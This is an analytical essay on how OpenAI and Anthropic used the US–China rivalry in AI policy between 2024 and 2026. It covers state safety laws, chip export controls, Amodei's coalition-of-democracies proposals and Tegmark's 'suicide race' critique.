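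Lehane therefore asked for government loans, guarantees and purchase commitments, faster permits, and a transmission programme on the scale of the interstate highways. He also suggested that projects in special AI zones might receive a national-security waiver from environmental review. The delay he complained of is real, since new transmission lines can take ten years or more to finish. Six months later OpenAI had better evidence for the comparison with China. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reported that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a third of total US capacity. Those figures support the claim that China can build power stations quickly, but they don't show how much of the electricity would go to AI.

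Lehane wrote that China had ambitious targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military, while American agencies waited 12 to 18 months for security approval of products that a private company could clear in one to three months. He wanted a faster approval process, temporary waivers, and federal money for custom models trained on classified data. OpenAI later gained a good deal of government business, including a 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

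Lehane's case for speed would survive without China, because he also promised growth, jobs and what he called the "freedom of intelligence". It doesn't depend on the safety material, which consists of voluntary testing for national-security dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that it was approaching AGI but didn't raise the possibility of people losing control of it. It described no use for the lead beyond prevailing, and it made no binding commitments.

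The audience explains part of this, since a company answering a government that has just declared dominance to be its policy will write about dominance. But OpenAI had published the blueprint, with much the same emphasis, before the White House asked for anything. The blueprint did mention OpenAI's testing and safety framework, in one paragraph.

### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) turned its export proposals into a product, OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help building data centres on their own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a joint fund for start-ups. In exchange, the partner country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme in the United States. OpenAI planned to begin with ten projects, all in coordination with the American government. In a later paper on the security of the programme, the first guiding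 principle OpenAI listed was to "extend and maintain our technology leadership".

Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) observed that OpenAI needs foreign expansion for its huge investments to pay off, and that it was also presenting the expansion as a way to counter China. Expansion could serve both purposes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be ‘democratic’?* (2025) found that it was not yet clear what makes the product democratic. OpenAI's answer is a set of principles about use: people choose how they direct AI, governments don't use it to amass control, and markets stay free. A government can sign up to these principles without holding elections, and the first partner OpenAI announced was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

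One defence is that it is better for such a state to depend on American suppliers, who can insist on conditions, than on Chinese ones. But that defence rests on alignment with the United States, so "democratic" describes the supplier, not the customer. Conditions such as a rule against using AI to control citizens also mean little if nobody checks how a partner government uses the data centre.

### Would safety rules hand China the lead?

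If OpenAI was right about state laws, rules written to make AI safer would make the world more dangerous by helping an authoritarian power catch up. In the March submission, Lehane wrote that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" and "may hinder" American competitiveness, but he did not estimate the damage. Scott Alexander tried to quantify it in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

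By his figures, the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. He then looked at the safety bills under discussion, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

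To estimate the cost of testing, he guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work, spend about 5 million and 15 million dollars a year, and he allowed 25 million for a large company. He thought a coming flagship model would cost at least 25 billion dollars to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would add more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8 times.

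If a factor of ten in compute is worth one to two years, and compute grows at a steady rate, a 2 per cent loss means a delay of three to six days. If Alexander is badly wrong and the true figure is 20 per cent, the delay is one to two months, which is noticeable but not enough to lose the race.

The sum depends on several things that might not hold.

- **Delay is not the same as cost.** A rule that makes a lab wait for a reviewer uses up calendar time, whatever the lab spends. A 30-day wait during which all other work stopped would cost five to ten times as much as Alexander's 2 per cent. Labs don't stop all other work, of course. They can train the next model while somebody examines the last one, so most of the delay would fall on sales and use.
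- **The cost is largely fixed.** Testing at 25 million dollars is a thousandth of a 25-billion-dollar run but a fortieth of a one-billion-dollar run, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay would take it to a quarter. The bills avoid this by applying to the biggest developers. A looser law could fall hard on small ones.
- **The figure of 1 per cent comes from informal conversations.** If unnamed lab employees have a bias, it probably runs towards overstating the burden, which would help Alexander's case, but it is still a guess.
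- **It leaves out most AI law.** Alexander excluded rules on how schools, hospitals and employers use AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. He thinks these could do real harm, because China's best chance lies in putting slightly weaker models to work faster.

Lehane's count of 781 bills covered every AI subject, but the specific protection he asked for covered rules on frontier-model security, which Alexander found cheap to comply with. OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state rules is stronger, because ten slightly different reporting systems cost more than one, and Alexander estimated the cost of only a single set of rules.

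Alexander also doubts that safety rules slow America down relative to China at all. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. A small rule now might also prevent a much heavier one after an accident. He argues that chip sales to China matter far more. According to Institute for Progress figures he cites, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips and ten times as much if smuggling continued, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed large-scale sales.

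His estimate does not cover stronger measures. The annual cap on capability growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 would cost far more than 2 per cent if only American companies obeyed it, which is why most people who favour such limits want China to accept them too. But the claim that safety rules would forfeit the lead looks weak when applied to the laws that legislators were proposing in 2025, some of which OpenAI later treated as a model.

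### The missing "safely"

American non-profits describe their mission every year in a tax return called Form 990. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024 and which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI used to say that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the new wording leaves out both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Fortune reported concern that OpenAI would play down safety now that investors with a share in the profits sat on its board.

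OpenAI could hardly have kept the clause about financial return after restructuring as a for-profit business, but it could have kept "safely". A charitable reading is that OpenAI went back to the wording of its Charter. But it had also been leaving "safely" out of the mission for months in papers meant for politicians. In the Economic Blueprint, OpenAI said it existed to ensure that AI "benefits everyone", and Lehane used almost the same phrase in March. The deletion fits the way OpenAI's policy writing was changing in 2025. It is weak evidence about the company's conduct, because such a general mission statement never obliged OpenAI to do or avoid anything in particular.

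### A federal blueprint and a place for China

During 2026 OpenAI's policy papers moved back towards rules. At a summit in India in February, Altman again called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Lehane confirmed in Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* that OpenAI supported global regulation with democratic countries in the lead. Lehane described a "nascent" network of national institutes that test models and might gradually agree on standards, a more modest arrangement than an inspectorate. He contrasted OpenAI's "democratic vision" with a "dark, doomer" one that would concentrate the technology in a few hands, so in his usage the opponent of democratic AI could be a cautious competitor as well as a dictator.

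On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in its marked-up copy that the blueprint came out the day after a White House executive order on frontier AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI now discussed loss of control and misalignment by name. It gave the most space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and said it could see early signs of this in existing systems.

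OpenAI proposed that the largest developers should assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to an independent audit every year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. In 2025 OpenAI had wanted voluntary testing in exchange for protection from liability, but it now wanted mandatory evaluation and no "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm.

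OpenAI also named SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as the foundation for federal legislation. It called this method, in which states try out rules and Congress adopts them nationally, "reverse federalism". OpenAI can say it has been consistent, because SB 1047 would have demanded considerably more than SB 53, and because it still wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. But if state safety laws are a sound foundation for a national one, the idea that they threaten national security needed more support than OpenAI gave it in 2025.

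OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and belong to democratic processes. This could mean that OpenAI accepts a limit on its own pace, or that it sees no need to slow down on its own. The details of the proposal favour the second reading for now. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. Developers would make the final decision and would have to publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress could later use what CAISI learns to slow the industry down, but the blueprint itself would not set a pace, so the labs would continue to set it in the meantime.

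OpenAI still appealed to competition between nations. It asked for tighter export controls and called the American lead in compute "a frontier safety strategy", reasoning that spare computing capacity would let the government evaluate, govern and deploy frontier systems when national security demanded it. This linked the lead to safety more fully than Altman had in 2024, but it fell short of the buffer argument because OpenAI did not propose using any of the lead to slow down. The blueprint also includes a passage similar to Bostrom's argument, under a heading that says defensive capabilities should grow faster than offensive ones.

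In May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, Lehane reopened the question of cooperating with China, which the 2024 op-ed had seemed to close. He told reporters that the United States could use its lead to build a global body for safer AI, with countries "including China" potentially taking part. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*, relaying Bloomberg, said it was unclear whether the administration would agree. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, thought such talks were worth exploring but would have limited results.

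The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers this "not a minor rhetorical shift" and argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a way to shut it out. Yet OpenAI kept asking for export controls, and three weeks later it asked for stronger ones. The two positions can coexist. In a July op-ed for the Financial Times, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, guard against "unsafe racing" between labs, and supply the technology to countries that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals.

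Inviting China to help set rules is easier than finding terms it would accept, because it would be joining a body under American leadership while America withheld the chips that Chinese developers most want. OpenAI seems to recognise the difficulty. In a plan published in June, it said there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, and that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Two years earlier, Altman had presented national competition as a reason to build faster.

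In September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. It also promised to argue for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if this slowed progress on its own models. Days later, before the United Nations General Assembly, it called for a global coalition on AI safety under American leadership (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). In July 2024, Altman had wanted an American-led coalition so that democratic AI would prevail. Now he had endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, and an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China on AI*). OpenAI's September promise to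 advocate is a weaker commitment than the Charter's undertaking to stop competing and assist a rival, but a stronger one than the voluntary testing it offered the White House in March 2025.

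## Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies

In October 2024, less than three months after Altman's op-ed, Dario Amodei published his own plan for keeping democracies ahead in AI. It takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay about the good AI might do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. In June 2026 he expanded those paragraphs into a programme for an international coalition. Altman had argued that democracies must prevail but said little about what would happen afterwards. Amodei gave his critics more to dispute because he described how the contest with authoritarian states might end.

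### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what could happen if "powerful AI" arrived soon and everything went right. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might exist as early as 2026. He expected it to improve health almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy, because AI can help either side in a conflict and will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

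His remedy was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. It has six steps.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, which in practice means training larger models as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses its AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick.
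5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to a growing group of countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy.
6. Its worst adversaries, by now isolated, find that they are better off accepting the same bargain, so they give up competing with the democracies.

Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also wanted democracies to use their better AI to open information channels that autocracies could not block, and he imagined dissidents carrying an AI adviser on how to undermine a dictator. He admitted all this would be very difficult.

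The plan's supporters included Corr (2025), who thought in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* that the offer to share AI's benefits was the original part, since strategists had long discussed military AI as a deterrent. He wanted to offer China the benefits on condition that it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea, and he urged the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months. The offer does improve on plain competition, because a government that expects a share of the benefits has somewhat less reason to race than one that expects only defeat.

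But it is hard to see why the Chinese Communist Party would accept. Under the plan, it would first stop competing, and foreign AI would then defeat its censorship. Ordinary Chinese people might gain a great deal, but the officials who would have to sign the agreement would lose one of their means of holding power. Amodei did not distinguish rulers from citizens when he wrote of adversaries becoming "better off".

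Amodei likened his proposed offer to share the benefits of AI to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. Similarly, an AI system that can design medicines may also be useful to someone designing a weapon, so sharing the benefits can mean sharing part of the coalition's lead.

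### What the 2024 essay leaves to safety

Amodei set the dangers aside. He explained that he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change how dangerous it is. He mentioned AI with the wrong goals only to say that this would take the discussion back to risks. He therefore described a world in which safety research has already succeeded.

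That assumption is reasonable in an essay about medicine, but it is a much bigger one in a strategy that includes scaling quickly, because the speed of scaling may affect whether safety research succeeds. Amodei did not discuss that possibility.

On the first test, Amodei's reason for speed in 2024 was authoritarianism. He argued that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The essay would predict the arrival of AI even without authoritarian states, but its argument for a coalition to hurry depends on them and not on the passages about safety. National security has replaced the safety-first rationale as the essay's case for speed, although Amodei was plainly still worried about safety.

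Amodei was more specific than Altman about the purpose of the lead, which was to gain military superiority and bargaining power. He did not suggest using it as extra time to make AI safe. This was a change from his Senate testimony in July 2023, when he argued that a protected lead would give America room to impose strict standards on its own companies. He gave no figure for the size of the lead, asking only for "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)".

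The essay contains no commitments. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Amodei did not explain what should happen if that policy required Anthropic to stop while the coalition was trying to scale quickly.

Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) similarly called on the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Amodei thanked Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, who co-wrote the report, for their comments on his next essay about the coalition.

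### The package of June 2026

Amodei had by then written *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker companion to the 2024 essay. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) called it a sequel. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he turned to what governments should do, beginning with testing. Anthropic had backed transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities posed serious cybersecurity risks, had convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough.

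Amodei proposed testing rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. This went considerably further than OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month, which would have let federal testers recommend changes but not stop a release.

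The blocking power Amodei proposed would apply to releasing models, not to training them. A lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, where loss of control might well begin. He accepted that tougher measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not want to legislate for that yet.

Amodei started the international part of the essay by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and saying it may be more important. He rejected the view, common in the industry, that AI is a matter of trade policy and that the aim is to spread American technology around the world. OpenAI made a similar case for OpenAI for Countries. Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses and assigned jobs to 50 million of them, including 40 million in military strategy, drones, weapons research and intelligence.

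He then compared a country with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Taken literally, this equates three years of AI progress with at least 500 years of weapons development. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal about 83 years, like Marines of 1944 fighting the infantry of 1861. The Marines would still win easily, so if the comparison is right, even a short lead would give a large military advantage.

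There are good reasons to doubt that a three-year lead in AI would be as valuable as Amodei thinks. In 2024 he had stressed that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for factories, hardware and experiments. A better drone design, for example, doesn't help an army until the drones are built. In *The Race to What?*, a response to a later Amodei essay, Bauschard (2026) asked what leading in AI means, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asked why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should become less important. Amodei may be right about the value of the lead, but he supported the claim with an analogy, not an estimate.

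The coalition itself combines several policies that governments usually pursue separately:

- **Chips.** Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, with tighter export controls.
- **Safety.** Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that companies face compatible standards and regulators can learn from each other.
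- **Defence.** They would help defend one another with AI, which means jointly producing enough cyberdefences, drones and classified compute.
- **Repression.** They would have to reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- **Benefits.** They would share economic gains, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines, and cooperate if AI destroyed jobs on a large scale.

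In the later essay, Amodei dropped "scaling quickly" from the list and replaced military superiority with mutual defence. He now specified that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and that states less similar to the founders could join if they met the coalition's standards. He hoped that the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

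On the first test, the June essay gives less reason for speed than its predecessor, because the lead would come mostly from denying chips to rivals. The proposal for mandatory testing does not depend on the references to China, and the case for the coalition would still be strong on military grounds without the safety material. Amodei made both arguments in earnest but did not connect them through the buffer argument. On the second test, the lead would be used for defence and to attract members, but he again did not say how large it should be. The essay improves most on the third test. He asked for a law that could stop Anthropic from selling its own products, and Anthropic published draft legislation and promised substantial money to support it. The proposal will not bind anyone until Congress passes something like it.

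### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied to the 2024 essay within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first side to build it would not win, because neither side would control it. He called this a "suicide race" to distinguish it from an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

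Much depends on how one compares the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of lasting dictatorship. Amodei takes both seriously. According to Corr, he estimated in 2023 that AI had a 10 to 25 per cent chance of destroying humanity. A commenter on Tegmark's post guessed that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is much more likely than that if nobody acts to prevent it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that without a race there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and a 50 per cent chance of lasting authoritarian rule if people keep control. The total chance of disaster is 55 per cent. Suppose a race led by democracies raises the chance of losing control to 25 per cent but cuts the chance of authoritarian rule, if people keep control, to 20 per cent. The total falls to 40 per cent, so racing is the better choice. Racing becomes the worse choice if it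 pushes the chance of losing control above about 44 per cent, and Tegmark evidently thinks the true figure is higher.

The comparison also leaves out any agreement between the two sides. If an agreement kept the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and cut that of authoritarian rule to 30 per cent, the total risk would be 37 per cent, slightly better than the race. Tegmark proposed something similar, in which each country would go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control, and forbid AGI until its makers can offer quantitative safety guarantees. Regulators already demand such guarantees for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below one in a million per hour. He expected the United States and China to adopt these standards for their own sakes and then press other countries to follow. He told the commenter that even somebody who fears dictatorship far more than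 extinction should not build a machine without a convincing plan for controlling it.

Tegmark's alternative is weakest if China declines it. Another commenter asked what America should do if China's leaders clearly wanted AGI as fast as possible. The commenter saw only two choices, following the entente plan or hoping that those leaders would change their minds. Tegmark believed that Chinese leaders worried more about extinction than Western leaders did, though the first commenter found the evidence for this fairly weak. Tegmark also defined tool AI as AI that people can control, so a system that turned out to be uncontrollable would never have been tool AI, and regulators would still need a way to identify such systems beforehand.

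Amodei's later proposals partly answer the objection. Tegmark had pointed to aviation and drug regulation as models in 2024, and by June 2026 Amodei was asking for an aviation-style regulator that would address loss of control, among other dangers. On 30 November he went further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and proposed rules that could block training as well as release when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. He also made the buffer argument that stricter export controls would preserve America's lead and so give companies room to develop models more carefully.

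Tegmark's objection holds against the 2024 essay, in which Amodei recommended speed without explaining how anyone would control the result. It is weaker against the later proposals, which would let a government stop a lab, but two parts of it still apply. Nobody has shown that a test can establish whether a system much smarter than its examiners is under control. And describing a short lead in terms of Marines and swordsmen gives other countries a strong reason to race, whatever safety rules the leader adopts.

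Tegmark later described the AI safety community as increasingly split into two camps. One, he said, believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should be the one to build it, which is how AI developers interpret differential development.

### The charge of nationalism

Some critics think the rivalry with China is mainly an excuse. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives and officials use the threat from China to justify an AI build-out that most Americans dislike. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) mocks Amodei for denying that he wants an AI cold war while telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

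This is not a very convincing account of Amodei's motives. Chip controls do hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he has an interest in them. But the June essay contains proposals that a simple nationalist would have little reason to make. He wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons within the United States, stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis, and give people facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. He also set conditions on how coalition members treat their own citizens.

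The charge is stronger when it concerns effects. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. China would see Amodei's coalition withholding chips, building AI-powered drones, and inviting it to join once its politics had changed. A government can also be repressive at home without being a military threat abroad, so evidence of censorship and surveillance does not by itself show how dangerous a Chinese lead would be to other countries.

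His September 2026 essay on pacing drew the sharpest reactions. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser agreed with Amodei that working with China would buy time for safety, but doubted that China would negotiate after he had called it a "grave danger". The adviser cited research suggesting that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, while conceding that the research concerned the public and not the leaders who make the decisions. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a commentary in the same newspaper, reports that China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and that Beijing wants an equal seat when governments set standards.

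Beijing would object to a plan for denying it chips however politely Amodei phrased it. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the dangers seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, milder language would help only a little, because Amodei's plan treats China's progress as a problem to solve.

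### Global risks and a partial membership

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but criticized the international part of his proposal. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) pointed out that a pathogen designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would also harm people in member states. He argued that rules on such dangers must be verified by inspectors wherever the danger is, including in countries outside the coalition. He added that for the rules to be legitimate, the countries expected to obey them must have some part in writing them.

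Amodei repeatedly compares AI with nuclear weapons, but Ryan thought Amodei had missed the lesson of nuclear institutions, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency were for rivals as well as allies. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, which Amodei himself used as an example in 2024, supports Ryan's point. It led to the creation of the agency, and the Soviet Union was a member from the start.

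Poorer countries appear in the June essay mainly as recipients of benefits, although their weaker health systems and cyber defences leave them more exposed than most. Anton Leicht, who studies the position of countries without frontier models, told 80,000 Hours that by default these countries will take on all the risk of AI and little of the benefit. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, a general argument about trade and technology, McFaul doubts that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will join one of two opposed blocs, particularly if Chinese companies sell cheaper AI models and China pays for roads and airports. The coalition's incentives will work only if it offers these countries more than Beijing does.

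Amodei replies that the coalition would start with willing states and grow. In a post that sets out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also argues that the best chance of engaging China on safety comes when America has secured its advantage in compute. This makes some sense, because a government that expects to overtake its rival soon has little reason to accept limits. But if America is sure of its lead, it may also see little reason to offer any, and China may refuse to sign rules that fix it in second place.

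The objection holds for only some of the coalition's purposes. A small group can control the supply of advanced chips, because only a few countries make the necessary machines, and it can organise its own defence. It cannot prevent a catastrophe that begins in a laboratory outside its membership, and companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models. The coalition would therefore start by excluding China, the country whose participation matters most for preventing loss of control.

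Ryan's remedy has difficulties too. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, and an authority wider than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. He acknowledges that in 2001 the United States walked away from ten years of negotiations on biological weapons inspections, and concludes that governments should start early. A United Nations process might easily take longer than the AI companies expect to need to build such systems. The two approaches are compatible, since a coalition can restrict chip sales and still negotiate with Beijing about loss of control, as Washington and Moscow negotiated about nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War. The June essay's plan for coordinating safety rules, though, mentions only the coalition's members.

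## Anthropic's case for chip export controls

Amodei's coalition of democracies could stay ahead of China only if China lacked the chips to catch up. Anthropic argued for withholding those chips in several documents between January 2025 and July 2026. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that if senators remembered a "single point" it should be about access to advanced chips. Much of the argument concerns quantities, such as how many chips China has and how far its models lag, so outsiders can check it more easily than most claims about democracy and autocracy.

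### The op-ed and DeepSeek

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, appealed to him in the Wall Street Journal. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most sciences, and that the first nations to build it would gain a strategic advantage. They said Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They proposed that such countries get the chips only if their data centres met verifiable security standards and committed not to help China's AI efforts.

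Sceptics expected these buyers to turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Amodei and Pottinger replied that there was no notable cluster of Huawei chips outside China. They also cited the chief executive of ASML, who thought the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chipmaking.

In their op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger gave China as the only reason for speed. They addressed safety in one sentence, asking the administration to assess the national-security threats of AI systems. They valued a lead because they thought gains in AI would probably compound, and they did not propose using any of that lead for precautions.

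Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, and Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent. V3, the general model R1 was built on, had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. If a Chinese company could come close to American models so cheaply, perhaps the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because its engineers were learning to use scarce compute more efficiently.

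Amodei (2025) answered within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He illustrated the scaling laws with the example of a $1 million model that solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model that solves 60 per cent. Better methods and hardware shift this curve, so each result becomes cheaper. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year.

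He then placed V3 on this curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by now cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse, so a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would be normal. If Sonnet cost $48 million, for example, V3 would be expected to cost $6 million, the figure that had caused the alarm. He also noted that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about a billion dollars, so its total spending was not vastly below that of American labs.

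Amodei's case for export controls depended on his claim that labs spend the savings from cheaper training on smarter models, which makes chips more valuable. He argued that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would still need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips too, he expected a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and America and its allies might make a temporary lead last because AI helps to build better AI.

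Amodei refuted the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant. But he wanted the lead for power, as he had in the op-ed, and did not make the buffer argument.

### Paris and the White House

Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 covered a wider range of subjects. It called the summit a "missed opportunity" and listed three subjects for the next one, starting with the need for democracies to keep the lead, followed by the security risks of AI, including systems that act against their makers' intentions, and then economic disruption. Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about labs' safety plans and to help outsiders measure the dangers. It urged faster policymaking to keep up with AI that was already advancing quickly.

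On 6 March, a week before OpenAI answered the same White House request, Anthropic (2025) submitted its proposals for the AI Action Plan. It wanted export controls to widen America's lead, and it made specific requests:

- The government should stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market. It was weaker than Nvidia's best chips at initial training but good at generating text, which labs do in huge quantities when they train models to reason.
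- Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips.
- The government should consider lowering the limit below which buyers in middle-tier countries needed no review. This was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.
- The bureau that enforces export controls should get more money.

Anthropic also wanted faster AI development and adoption in the United States. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits, and AI in every federal workflow that processes text, images, audio or video. These requests resemble OpenAI's, and the main difference was in testing. OpenAI had offered a voluntary partnership in return for relief from state laws, while Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and said that developers like itself should have to test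 their systems if evidence showed critical national-security risks. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious.

Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony centred on the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic presented the same concern as a matter of national security, alongside chip controls. This may have been the best way to keep safety on the agenda of an administration that cared about dominance.

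### A defence of California's safety law

By the autumn of 2025, opponents of AI regulation were criticizing Anthropic's position on state AI laws, saying that such laws would slow American companies and give China the lead. OpenAI had made the same argument to the White House in March. Anthropic had supported SB 53 in California and opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

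In a statement Anthropic published that October, Amodei responded that if the lead was what mattered, the real danger was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", which China could not make itself. A disclosure law that applied only to the largest developers was minor by comparison, he wrote. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to Chinese-controlled firms, which cost it significant revenue.

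The reply works against people who oppose safety laws to protect the American lead but would sell chips to China. The administration had agreed in July 2025 to license sales of the H20 there. Somebody who opposes both the laws and the sales still has an argument, because even a small burden counts, but the laws would have a much smaller effect than the sales. Alexander estimated that laws like SB 53 would reduce American compute by about 2 per cent. In the projections he cites, large-scale chip sales cut the American advantage from tenfold to twofold.

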